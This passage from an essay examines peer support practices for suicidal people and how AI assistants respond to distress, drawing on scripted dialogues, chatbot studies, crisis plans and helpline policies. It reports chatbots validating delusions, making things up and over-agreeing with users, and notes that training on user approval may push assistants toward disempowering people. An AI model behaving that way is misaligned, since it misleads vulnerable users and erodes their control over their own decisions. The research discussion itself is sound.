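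Mead and Kuno read all three moves as attempts to relieve Fred's fear. Fred first tries to change Joe's mind because, if Joe agrees to live, Fred can stop worrying about what will happen and who will be blamed. The righting reflex explains why this goes badly. Fred argues for living, which leaves Joe to argue out loud that his children don't need him.

The recovery story is harder to criticize, since telling one's story is a core peer support practice. But Fred tells it before he has learned anything about Joe's life, and as a teacher with a method to pass on. Mead and Kuno want supporters to ask why they are telling a story at that moment. Fred tells his story because he has learned to use it and persuasion has failed.

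The threat of hospital might stop Joe from talking about suicide but not from thinking about it, so it would relieve Fred even if it did nothing for Joe. Mead and Kuno point out that Joe stays out of hospital, which a service could record as a success. But he understands nothing new about his situation, and the two men have settled into the roles of helper and helped.

In the second version, Fred has thought about his own part in this pattern. When Joe says he is suicidal, Fred says that it must be awful and that he is sorry it has been so hard. Joe says he has been going round in circles, and that the pattern is almost comfortable because he knows it so well. Fred replies that he often falls into feeling suicidal too, and that his first reaction has always been to think he must keep Joe safe. Joe admits this makes him angry because everyone else has done the same, even if Fred is nicer about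 it. Fred asks what gets the two of them stuck and what might help them out of it.

Fred still has the urge to take charge, but now he tells Joe about it instead of acting on it. He doesn't attach a lesson to what he shares about himself. Joe can object to how Fred treats him, which he had no chance to do while he was fending off arguments. Fred ends with a question he can't answer himself.

The example is persuasive partly because Mead and Kuno wrote both men's lines. They report no outcome for Joe or any real person, and they end by asking what kind of research would show the advantages of their approach. In their second version, Joe responds to sympathy with insight into his own habits. A real Joe might have repeated that nothing could stop him, and the script doesn't show how Fred would answer that. Fred also never asks whether Joe is likely to act tonight. Fred's disclosure could go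 wrong too, since a man who thinks he is no good to anyone may not be helped by feeling responsible for Fred as well.

Mead and Kuno are also too quick to treat fear as a distortion. Fred may be frightened because Joe is in danger, and he may mention the children because he cares what happens to them. Some people are later grateful that somebody insisted they go to hospital. Others come out feeling worse and resolve never to tell anyone again, the harm Mead and Kuno have in mind. An invented conversation can't show which result is more common, but it does show that a supporter can use an approved technique, such as a recovery story, mainly to manage their own discomfort. Checking that the technique was used is therefore a poor way to judge the support.

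### How readily AI assistants give advice

An assistant can offer solutions too early, even though it has no fear to manage. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues wrote two scripts of five or six messages each. In one, a man was caught between his girlfriend and his parents, and in the other, a person described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to each message, and the researchers coded these alongside chatbots' replies. The therapists then commented on anonymised conversations with ChatGPT and two AI companions, Pi and Replika.

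| Average across both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The therapists thought the chatbots were good at validating feelings but gave advice to people they knew almost nothing about. One pointed out that the man might have met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another compared the chatbots' directive tone to that of an intern who badly wants to help. In the suicidal part of the second script, the chatbots, which had been directive about relaxation, became tentative, whereas therapists said they become directive when someone is in danger.

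The study is small, and its chatbots date from May 2024. The scripts were also fixed, so therapists never got answers to the questions they asked. The study used therapists rather than peer supporters, who can be just as quick to give advice. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts criticised some peer supporters for giving advice too soon.

Later work finds a similar habit in other models. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, split 472 Reddit posts into pieces and gave a model one piece at a time, roughly as a person might tell a story in a chat. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave advice in 58.9% of its 3,170 replies, often before it had the whole story. It validated the user in 55.7%, but that figure is less reliable because human coders rarely agreed on what counted as validation.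 Both Llama and a second small model taught less when their internal signals suggested more distress. Star and colleagues warn that affirmation can gradually replace guidance the user wants, which is the opposite of the failure the therapists saw.

Newer and larger models offer a lot of comfort. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts, half venting and half seeking advice. Three soothing behaviours, such as validating feelings, each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. The model soothed more in reply to venting posts than to requests for advice, so it adjusted to what people seemed to want, but it also agreed more with the venting users' accounts of events. Prompting it to reply as a close friend increased this agreement, and prompting it to reply as a therapist reduced it. A developer who makes an assistant friendlier so that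 it stops giving advice may therefore get one that agrees too much. Someone who writes that their manager fired them out of spite doesn't need the assistant to offer a plan or to agree about the manager's motive.

*HEART* (2026) compared human replies with those of 16 models across 300 emotional support dialogues. The main difference was that models relied mostly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a wider range of strategies. When the person in distress was angry or resisted help, models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere, while people were more likely to name the tension. Raters still preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, and a polished reply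 may appeal more to them than to the person with the problem.

How much an assistant asks seems to depend a lot on how its developers built it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often tell when a question is ambiguous but rarely ask what the user meant, and it recommends training that rewards asking as well as accuracy. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that an older version of ChatGPT gave mainly informational replies to 40 of 42 messages about depression, while Woebot, a chatbot built for mental health, asked clarifying questions in 97.3% of its replies. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) also found that models varied widely in crisis-intervention skill. In conversations with seven simulated help-seekers, scored by an AI grader on a 36-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 31.1, GPT-4.1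 22.9 and Mistral Medium 19.6.

Users may tolerate questions better than developers expect. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 participants, which found that people with health questions valued being asked about their situation even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Users also have some reason to want advice that fits their situation, because people act on it. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a model's advice after one 20-minute session, including advice on decisions that were hard to reverse. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had produced no measurable benefit to their well-being. This weakens the case for advising everyone by default, though it doesn't show that asking questions first would have worked better.

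### A lost job and a sleepless night

Suppose a user writes at four in the morning that they lost their job on Tuesday and haven't slept since. They don't mention suicidal thoughts or ask a question. A solution-first reply might begin, "I'm sorry, that sounds really stressful. Here are some steps you can take," then give separate sections on unemployment benefits, a budget, the user's CV, former colleagues, caffeine and breathing exercises, and end by recommending a therapist. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* describes an unadapted model responding in much the same way to a simulated patient worried about job security.

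Another assistant might write: "Losing your job is hard, and lying awake over it makes it harder. Do you want to talk about what happened, or is a practical worry like the rent keeping you up?"

Every item in the first reply could be correct and the reply might still not help. The user may be awake because they haven't told their partner, which no heading covers. The list is also long, and an exhausted person has to read all of it and work out which part applies. The second reply takes about ten seconds to read and lets the user choose the subject. It offers two possibilities because an open question such as "what do you need right now?" can be hard to answer on no sleep. Staff at one New Zealand crisis house similarly offered very distressed new arrivals tea, quiet and perhaps an omelette, and left conversations about choices until a day or two later.

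The first reply does have one advantage, because in many places unemployment benefit runs from the date of the claim, and someone who spends a week talking about their feelings could lose a week's money. The second assistant could fix this by adding one sentence that suggests making a claim this week and offers help with the form now or later. This is neutral, time-sensitive information that the user is free to ignore until morning.

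### Practical steps, chest pain and reassurance

If the same user asks how to claim benefits and what to tell the landlord, the assistant should answer. They have said what they want, and another question about their feelings would delay that help. The rule against doing for people "what they can do for themselves" makes more sense if it applies to decisions. The assistant can then draft the letter to the landlord but leave it to the user whether to ask for more time, offer part of the rent or move out. Taken literally, the rule might forbid even drafting the letter, since the user could presumably write one, and it would rule out most of what people use assistants for.

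Suppose instead that the user mentions a crushing pain in their chest and trouble breathing. The assistant should tell them to call an ambulance in its first sentence, because a frightened person may not read a second paragraph. The cause could be panic after three nights without sleep, but the assistant can't examine the user, and waiting to find out could be fatal. Miller and Rollnick allow for cases like this. They think the model of a helper who supplies what the person lacks suits an infection, and that life-saving skills are vital in a health crisis. Giving this instruction is compatible with not fixing, because the user almost certainly wants to survive a heart attack, lacks information that the assistant has, and still makes the call themselves. Suicidal danger is harder because it is unclear whether the person wants to live.

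An advocate warned Ajmani and colleagues that someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may be seeking reassurance as a compulsion. They might ask whether a stomach ache could be cancer, feel better when the assistant explains that it is very unlikely, and ask again 20 minutes later. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, the relief itself strengthens the urge to ask again. An assistant can keep answering indefinitely, so nothing interrupts the cycle. One person interviewed for *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* had seen a video linking a favourite food to liver disease, and had since spent hours every day researching diet and health.

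Reassuring someone who keeps asking the same health question is a kind of fixing, since it removes the discomfort without leaving the person better able to bear it. The assistant could point out that it has already answered the question twice, ask whether another answer would help for longer than the last one did, and offer to keep the user company while the urge to ask passes. If the user has agreed with a therapist on how to handle these moments, the assistant can help them stick to that. Refusing outright to answer health questions would be a mistake, because most people who ask once just want to know. Repetition is a better signal than a guess at a diagnosis. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, the unadapted model almost immediately guessed at a diagnosis and offered tips when a simulated patient described washing their hands 20 times every morning. Repetition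 is still an imperfect guide, because people with OCD can also have heart attacks. If the symptom is new or getting worse, the assistant should treat it as it would anyone else's.

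## Agency and self-determination in distress

Supporters who try not to fix things will sometimes watch a person make what looks like a mistake. Peer support involves accepting this, because it treats agency as something people need in order to recover, not a reward for recovering.

### What agency means in peer support

The *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters* describe making decisions about one's own life as a fundamental right. Supporters set out options, encourage people to try new things, and help them learn when a choice goes badly. They aim to help people move from depending on the mental health system to their "chosen level of freedom and inclusion", so someone who wants to keep a weekly appointment for life is not failing at recovery.

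Some choices will be risky. In the 1970s disability advocates began to call the right to make such choices the dignity of risk, arguing that protecting people from every failure also denies them an ordinary life. Suppose a teacher wants to go back to work two months after a breakdown. Her family and her doctor think it is too soon, and they may be right. But other people take jobs they can't cope with, and nobody makes them prove first that they will succeed. A peer supporter would tell her about part-time posts and sick pay, admit to being worried, and help her prepare if she still wanted to go back.

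Agency is different from being left alone, following good advice, or feeling better. If the supporter had only told the teacher that the decision was hers, she might never have learned that she could go back part-time. She could follow good advice by staying at home and still feel that her doctor had made the decision. Her first month back might be miserable, and she might still be glad she chose to return. A company could therefore raise its users' satisfaction, or get more of them to take its assistant's advice, without giving them any more control over their lives.

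### The argument for following a person's choices in a crisis

Most people would let the teacher decide. Peer support applies the same principle to someone in crisis, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People have a right to make decisions about their own lives.
2. Distress, even severe distress, does not by itself remove the ability to make them.
3. People usually know better than a helper what has helped or harmed them before.
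4. Overruling people does its own damage, because it takes away more of their control and teaches them not to tell anyone next time.

It follows that support should be guided by the person's choices in a crisis as it is at other times.

Few people reject the right of a person in distress to make their own decisions, but many think it has exceptions, such as when paramedics treat an unconscious stranger without asking. The claim that people in distress know their own situation best is convincing for questions like which relative to ring or which hospital to avoid. It is less so for whether the feeling will pass, because a helper who has seen many crises may know more about that.

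How much damage overruling people does is an empirical question. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) suggest that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a standard helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. They offer this as an example, not a finding. They want chatbots to work like community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to notice a crisis, calm it and connect the person to help. The chatbot would keep talking, look for next steps with the user, and perhaps let them practise a call to a crisis line.

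Even so, Kaveladze and colleagues want a chatbot to recommend emergency care when appropriate, including when the user objects. A recommendation fits the four premises because it leaves the decision with the user, but active rescue without consent would not. Some authors have an interest in what the paper recommends. Several work or have worked for Microsoft, and the paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed design guidelines. Two others work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

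Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, reject the conclusion for acute crises. They argue that immediate safety should come before empowerment in these cases, because focusing on empowerment could delay help the person needs. Their data do not test this judgement, but it is reasonable if a crisis can leave someone unable to decide, which the second premise denies.

### Whiteside on how a crisis narrows thinking

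Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, runs Now Matters Now, a nonprofit that holds free peer support groups. In an interview for Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), she describes an acute suicidal state as being "on fire emotionally". The person mostly wants relief from pain, but they can see only death as a way to get it. They can't easily remember how they got through earlier crises, and they don't realise that their wish to die will probably be much weaker within days or even hours.

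If she is right, a decision to die in that state may not reflect what the person wants over any longer period. Preventing the death could then protect their agency, since they would still be able to make later decisions. Death is also permanent, whereas a person can often recover from unwanted help, though some never trust a service again.

Whiteside wants a chatbot to find out whether someone may act today or has thoughts that come and go. If the person may act today, it should concentrate on the next ten minutes, offer to connect them to 988, the US crisis line, and suggest ways to lower their stress during the call. The greater the distress, the more firmly it should direct them towards other people. But she points out that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear losing control of their choices. A coalition she belongs to has asked AI companies to avoid "carceral" responses,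 meaning those that involve police or detention. Her version of the objection therefore supports firmness and a fast route to a human much more than it supports force.

Narrowed thinking probably affects some decisions more than others. A man who can't imagine next week may still know that he would rather talk to his sister than to a stranger, and that a police visit made things worse last time. The objection is therefore a strong reason to delay irreversible decisions but a weaker reason to take over the rest. It also applies better to a sudden crisis than to suicidal thoughts that have lasted for years, because the person has had calm periods in which to think about them. Helpers can also misuse the objection by treating every suicidal statement as proof that someone can't decide, which leaves the person no way to show otherwise.

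### Plans that people make while they are well

Advance plans offer a way round the objection, because people can decide how others should treat them in a crisis before their thinking narrows.

The best-known example is the Wellness Recovery Action Plan, which Fred recommended to Joe in Mead and Kuno's script. Mary Ellen Copeland developed it in Vermont in the late 1990s with other people who had lived through mental distress. The person writes down their triggers and how to respond to them, what they do each day to stay well, and the early signs that things are going wrong. In a separate crisis plan, they describe what they are like when well, which signs mean that others should take over, and which signs mean that others should hand control back. They also name the people they trust to take over and the treatments they accept or refuse.

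An advance statement records someone's wishes about their care, for staff to consult if that person later can't express them. An advance directive is similar but has legal force in some places. According to a short explanation for patients in *Prompt Engineering a Schizophrenia Chatbot* (2024), a directive can name a relative or caregiver as an advocate and can cover medication, money and housing.

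With such a plan, a supporter who takes charge during a crisis may still be following the person's own decision, but the person may now reject what they wrote. Someone who wrote in her plan that her brother should take her to hospital may refuse to go when he arrives. He then has to either overrule what she wants now or abandon the plan in the situation she wrote it for. Her earlier decision deserves more weight if she made it after several similar crises and told him to expect a refusal, and less if a nurse filled in the form for her on the day she left hospital. People in their first crisis usually have no plan.

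### What a crisis plan in an AI assistant would involve

*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) proposes an opt-in advance directive for chatbots. Users would describe behaviour that might show they were in crisis and choose what should happen then, such as extra reality-checking or a suggestion to talk to a particular person. They could also describe their close companions and how they usually spend time with people, so the chatbot could include those people among the options it offered. The paper suggests inviting everyone to create a directive, partly to make doing so seem less shameful.

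For example, a user might write, while she is calm, that messages after 2 a.m. three nights in a row usually mean she is in trouble. When that happens, she wants the assistant to ask directly about suicide, help her write to her brother before it mentions a helpline, and leave out breathing exercises, which she hates. These instructions are more useful than a general preference for warmth because they specify what the assistant should look for and what it should do.

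Suppose that two months later, at 3 a.m., she tells the assistant to ignore the plan. The plan is of little use if the assistant complies at once, but if it refuses, she has lost control to software. She could settle this beforehand by choosing to have any change take effect the next afternoon. That delay should apply only to what the assistant writes to her. Consent to contact her brother is more serious, and she should be able to withdraw it at any time unless she has explicitly agreed otherwise.

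A plan could also be a way to avoid help. Whiteside reports that suicidal people share instructions telling a chatbot not to refer them to anyone. An assistant can't tell whether someone was calm when they wrote such an instruction, so it is safer to let a plan change how the assistant offers help than to let it stop the assistant from offering any.

Privacy is another difficulty, since the plan would be a detailed account of someone's worst moments. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) proposes that apps ask for a person's directive before they start and collect no data without one. It argues that users might speak more freely if they did not fear action without their knowledge or consent.

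A stored plan might also make the assistant feel more like a confidant, but a recent trial is somewhat reassuring. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots knew personal details from a survey or earlier conversations. Users' sense of closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although five days is a short test.

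These plans for chatbots are still proposals. *The Agony of Opacity* warns that extra steps could put people off, because many value chatbots for being easy to use. An assistant could start with one question after a difficult conversation, asking what the user would want it to do if this happens again.

### Dependence over a month and a year

A crisis plan covers one crisis, but people who talk to an assistant every day may also gain or lose agency gradually. Researchers have mostly studied these gradual changes indirectly, by measuring dependence.

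*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The association was largest for dependence (a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness).

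Participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have used ChatGPT more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this.

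*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal issues before and after the month. The participants could choose AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
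| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is better evidence of cause than the figures on daily use. Talking about personal matters made people more willing to do so with AI again and less likely to choose a human. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often also shifted further towards preferring AI, although this is only a correlation. A changed preference becomes a loss of agency if people let friendships lapse and later have nobody to turn to, but otherwise they may simply have found something they like. Shi and colleagues asked people which they would prefer but did not track whom they turned to.

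In another trial, people grew more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it warmer or colder (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The warm versions joked, claimed lived experience and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 have a single conversation. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and slightly more reliance.

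The subject of conversation had a larger effect on reliance. People who discussed emotional topics scored 7 points higher than those who discussed politics in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. The reliance measure counted acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, and someone could do both without giving up their own judgement. But it is a poor sign for agency if people come to need something that isn't improving their lives.

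Only one of these studies covers a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and followed 439 of them for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. However, most of the original users did not return for the follow-up, and the study did not use random assignment. Existing measures of dependence may also need work. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that dependence scales did not match young adults' own reports of whether they were dependent. How often they turned to a chatbot and how their use had changed seemed more informative than the length of each session.

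### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for more direct signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Asking for guidance does not count as disempowering, and neither does losing a skill one no longer needs.

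The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. Even the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were vulnerable. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

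In 0.018% of conversations, users had come to harm by acting on Claude's help in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The researchers give "it wasn't me" as one example of how users expressed this. The true rate is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. An assistant therefore has reason to ask what the user wants to say before drafting a message to an ex-partner, though this hardly matters for routine letters, such as one to a gas company.

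Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average when people had acted and regretted it, but higher when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trains its assistant on users' immediate approval may therefore train it to take decisions away from people.

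Anthropic was studying its own product and used one of its own models to classify the conversations. The model's ratings were within one severity level of human raters' in over 95% of cases, but that is a loose standard because there were only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation separately and could not follow a person over time. Together, the study and the trials give more evidence of growing reliance than of growing agency. The study also suggests that most conversations do not damage agency, and that the risk is highest in the kinds of personal conversations that people in distress are most likely to have.

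### A child who wants nobody to know

Suppose a 12-year-old tells an assistant that she has been hurting herself and doesn't want any adult to find out. The argument for following her choice is weaker than it would be for an adult, because she is still learning to weigh consequences and adults have a duty to protect her. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposals to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards and some limits on agency for younger children. Companies' age checks and the law will partly determine in advance how much choice she has.

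The assistant could be clear that an adult needs to know, but still let her choose which one and help her work out what to say first. It shouldn't assume the adult must be a parent, since a parent may be the person hurting her. If she learns that telling someone means losing all control over what happens next, she may not tell anyone again. At 17 she should have much more say over the pace and kind of help, but at either age, immediate danger to her life is a good reason to involve an adult even if she objects.

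### Mania and psychosis

Following a person's stated wishes can also go wrong when those wishes depend on a delusion. Suppose a man has slept two hours a night all week and feels wonderful and decisive. He asks an AI assistant to help him resign from his job and give away his savings because he believes he has been chosen for a mission. If the assistant drafts the resignation letter, it helps him act on a belief he may not hold next month.

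*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) warns that chatbots may validate grandiose or persecutory beliefs. An earlier version of its abstract proposes personalised instructions, regular check-ins and digital advance statements for people with psychotic disorders. Such plans suit mania well, because it often recurs and many people know their own early signs. The man could have asked the assistant in advance to mention his lack of sleep, hold back from helping with large gifts, and suggest that he ring a named friend.

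*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot use was one of several influences on their illness. It suggests that clinicians discuss with patients a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis. A patient who agrees to this while well is exercising self-determination. Staff who impose the restriction without asking may prevent harm, but they are making the decision for the patient.

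If the man has no plan, the assistant could take his excitement seriously, say that it does not share his belief, and suggest that he get several nights of sleep before doing anything he can't reverse. It should not assume that everyone who holds an unusual belief or hears voices is unable to make their own decisions, and someone who is overjoyed about a new job may just be happy.

### A competent adult who seeks a lawful assisted death

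Canada allows medical assistance in dying for some adults whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, and for some others whose illness or disability causes unbearable suffering. In 2024 the government again postponed extending it to people whose only condition is a mental illness. Since then, 67 peer supporters from eight provinces and one territory have discussed online how to support people who are considering medical assistance in dying.

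Some peer supporters who work with people considering an assisted death see self-determination as more than the right to consent or refuse. In their view, people also need to know their options and have real ones to choose from. A supporter might therefore look for services with someone, or go to an assessment with them and take notes. Supporters do not judge who is eligible for an assisted death, and they try not to steer anyone towards or away from one. They can still tell the person that they hope they will live and that they would miss them. They also offer a place to express doubt, because people may hide changing feelings from assessors for fear of losing their eligibility. Some people who have asked for an assisted death found that having the request taken seriously helped them cope, or led them to delay the death or decide that they wanted to live.

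The main worry is that a choice can be competent without being free. Nearly half of those who request an assisted death when their natural death is not foreseeable describe loneliness as part of their suffering. Disability advocates argue that a choice between degrading living conditions and death is not a real choice. A supporter who refuses to influence the decision might accompany someone to a death that decent housing would have prevented. The Canadian supporters share much of this concern, so they put a lot of effort into finding alternatives, but they can't provide housing or end a person's pain.

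Whiteside's objection is weak here, because clinicians assess the person's capacity and the wish has usually lasted much longer than a brief crisis. An assistant can explain the law and the assessment, including how to withdraw a request, and describe palliative care and disability support. Referring the person to a helpline instead would treat a lawful question as an emergency. The assistant should not help anyone bypass the process or provide methods.

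If the same user writes that the assessors have refused them and they intend to die tonight, the objection applies again. The Canadian supporters would stay, listen, say honestly that they want the person to live, and accept that they can't make that happen. Whiteside would want the assistant to immediately offer to connect the user directly with a crisis worker.

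## How peer-run services respond to suicidal people, and with what results

Some peer-run services respond to suicidal people much as the Canadian supporters do, staying with the person and leaving the decision to them. Others have adopted the risk questions that clinicians ask, so the word "peer" in a service's name is a poor guide to how it will respond when someone mentions suicide.

### Groups, warmlines, respites and safe spaces

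In Alternatives to Suicide groups, which began in western Massachusetts in the late 2000s, people talk about their suicidal thoughts with others who have had them. The facilitators have been suicidal themselves. When someone says they want to die, a facilitator takes the pain seriously, asks what is behind it, shares some of their own experience, and tries to help the person feel less isolated. Nobody scores the person's risk. If someone seems close to acting, the facilitator keeps talking with them and offers help in reaching other support. The groups do not treat talk of suicide as a reason to call the police, so people who stay silent elsewhere for fear of being locked up can speak. However, facilitators need steady nerves, and a group that meets once a week can't look after anyone between meetings.

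A warmline is a phone or text line for people who want to talk before their distress becomes an emergency. Peer supporters usually answer it, and the caller chooses the subject. If a caller is in immediate danger, many lines transfer them to a crisis line, and some will send emergency services.

*Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention* (Smith, Giugni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 papers on peer-led support for people in distress or suicidal crisis. One paper was about a helpline for perinatal depression, whose volunteers had lived through it or supported someone who had. They received 24 hours of training, including risk assessment, plus a suicide intervention course, and a coordinator supported them. Callers said the main difference from other helplines was talking to someone with the same experience.

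A peer respite is a house where someone in or near a crisis can stay for a short time. One survey in the review covered 32 of them in 14 US states. Peer staff run them day and night, and people stay there instead of going to hospital, or between leaving hospital and going home. At one California respite, staff supported guests, planned outings, organised the cooking and put people in touch with other services. Respites often address extreme danger at admission, and some turn away people in extreme states because they lack staff or money. They also face a dilemma over people with unstable housing, who might benefit from a stay but would then have to leave for the street.

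Staff at the same California respite, the first in the state, thought it had reduced emergency hospital stays. They also thought it had never become truly peer-run, because they had to admit people who did not fit its philosophy and work under managers who made decisions without them. Their complaint about the whole service is the one Penney makes about paid peer work.

Non-clinical safe spaces, also called safe havens, give people in distress an alternative to hospital emergency departments. They started in the UK, and Australia has since tried them. People with lived experience help design them, and visitors do not have to be suicidal. At a similar American service, guests liked being able to relax and take their time, but some felt that a staff member did not believe they were in crisis. At a residential service for people at risk of suicide, peers and mental health workers helped guests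 make safety plans, with clinical oversight from a psychologist.

Some people would rather not talk to a peer. In one women's prison, prisoners trained by Samaritans offered a confidential listening service. Women who self-harmed preferred to talk to staff, partly because they doubted that another prisoner would keep a confidence. In an emergency department where peers told patients about an alternative service, 64% said they would not use it.

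### Two helplines' rules on emergency services

Samaritans, the British and Irish listening charity, is not strictly a peer service, since its volunteers need not have been suicidal, but it shares peer services' belief that callers should make their own decisions. Volunteers keep calls confidential and will call an ambulance for a caller who wants one. They may also call one without the caller's agreement if the caller seems unable to make decisions. Confidentiality also has exceptions for court orders, information about terrorism, and serious concerns about the safety of a child or vulnerable adult.

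Trans people founded Trans Lifeline, a US hotline, in 2014 and staff it themselves. Under its stricter rule on active rescue, operators do not send police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. The hotline reasons that a police visit can itself be dangerous for a trans person, and that callers who fear one will hide how suicidal they are.

For a caller who is thinking clearly and refuses help, the two rules lead to the same outcome. They differ when someone is very drunk or barely conscious, or when a crisis has narrowed their thinking in the way Whiteside describes. Samaritans' rule allows an ambulance to be sent in these cases, but a volunteer has to judge the caller's capacity from a voice on the phone, and the caller can't know in advance what the volunteer will decide. A consent rule is easier to explain and to trust, but under it, callers who can't or won't agree to help don't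 get it, even if they would later have been glad of it.

### Mead and Hilton on safety contracts

Many services have tried to avoid this choice by asking suicidal people to agree to a safety contract, a signed or spoken promise not to harm themselves for a certain time. A safety plan instead sets out what the person can do and whom they can contact when things get worse.

In 2003 Shery Mead and David Hilton, who ran the office of consumer affairs in New Hampshire's mental health department, published a case against these contracts. Both had been through psychiatric crises. *Crisis and Connection* begins with how talk of suicide affects the listener. In their experience of training peers and professionals, even people who believed in choice tended to withdraw from the conversation, start analysing, and watch their words in case the wrong one set off an attempt. Workers also feared lawsuits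 and reprimands from supervisors.

The contract then gives the frightened supporter some relief, and Mead and Hilton call it a way of controlling the supporter's discomfort. The other person can hardly refuse this apparent agreement, because the supporter has made it a condition of carrying on talking. The person who signs learns that their feelings are too dangerous to discuss and that others doubt their ability to make good decisions. Mead and Hilton expect this to make matters worse, because they see suicidal feelings partly as a response to powerlessness. Fred's warning about hospital, in the script about Joe, has the same fault.

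One of the two, apparently Mead, describes calling a crisis hotline many years earlier. She felt terrible, wanted to hurt herself, and wondered how bad it would be if her life ended. Her children were due home in a couple of hours, and she hoped venting would put her in better shape to see them. The worker soon began asking the standard questions about safety, suicidal thoughts and plans. The caller replied that she always had suicidal feelings and was calling so she would not keep dwelling on them.

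The worker never asked the woman what was going on in her life. She was fighting for custody of three young children, with her psychiatric records being used to threaten her, while studying full-time and working part-time. When the worker asked her to contract for safety, she began to wonder whether her feelings were more dangerous than she had realised. She agreed because she expected that refusing would bring the police. She thanked the worker profusely, hung up and fell apart, in her words "left carrying the affect for both of us".

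She imagines the call going differently if the worker had opened with "What happened?", admitted to being scared but promised to stay on the line, or mentioned once feeling something similar. Only the last of these requires lived experience.

This is one person's memory of one bad call, and the worker might tell it differently. But it shows a weakness in any promise to stay safe. The caller had a strong reason to say yes whether or not it was true, so the worker could learn almost nothing from her answer. The worker heard thanks and a promise to ring back, and so had good reason to record the call as a success.

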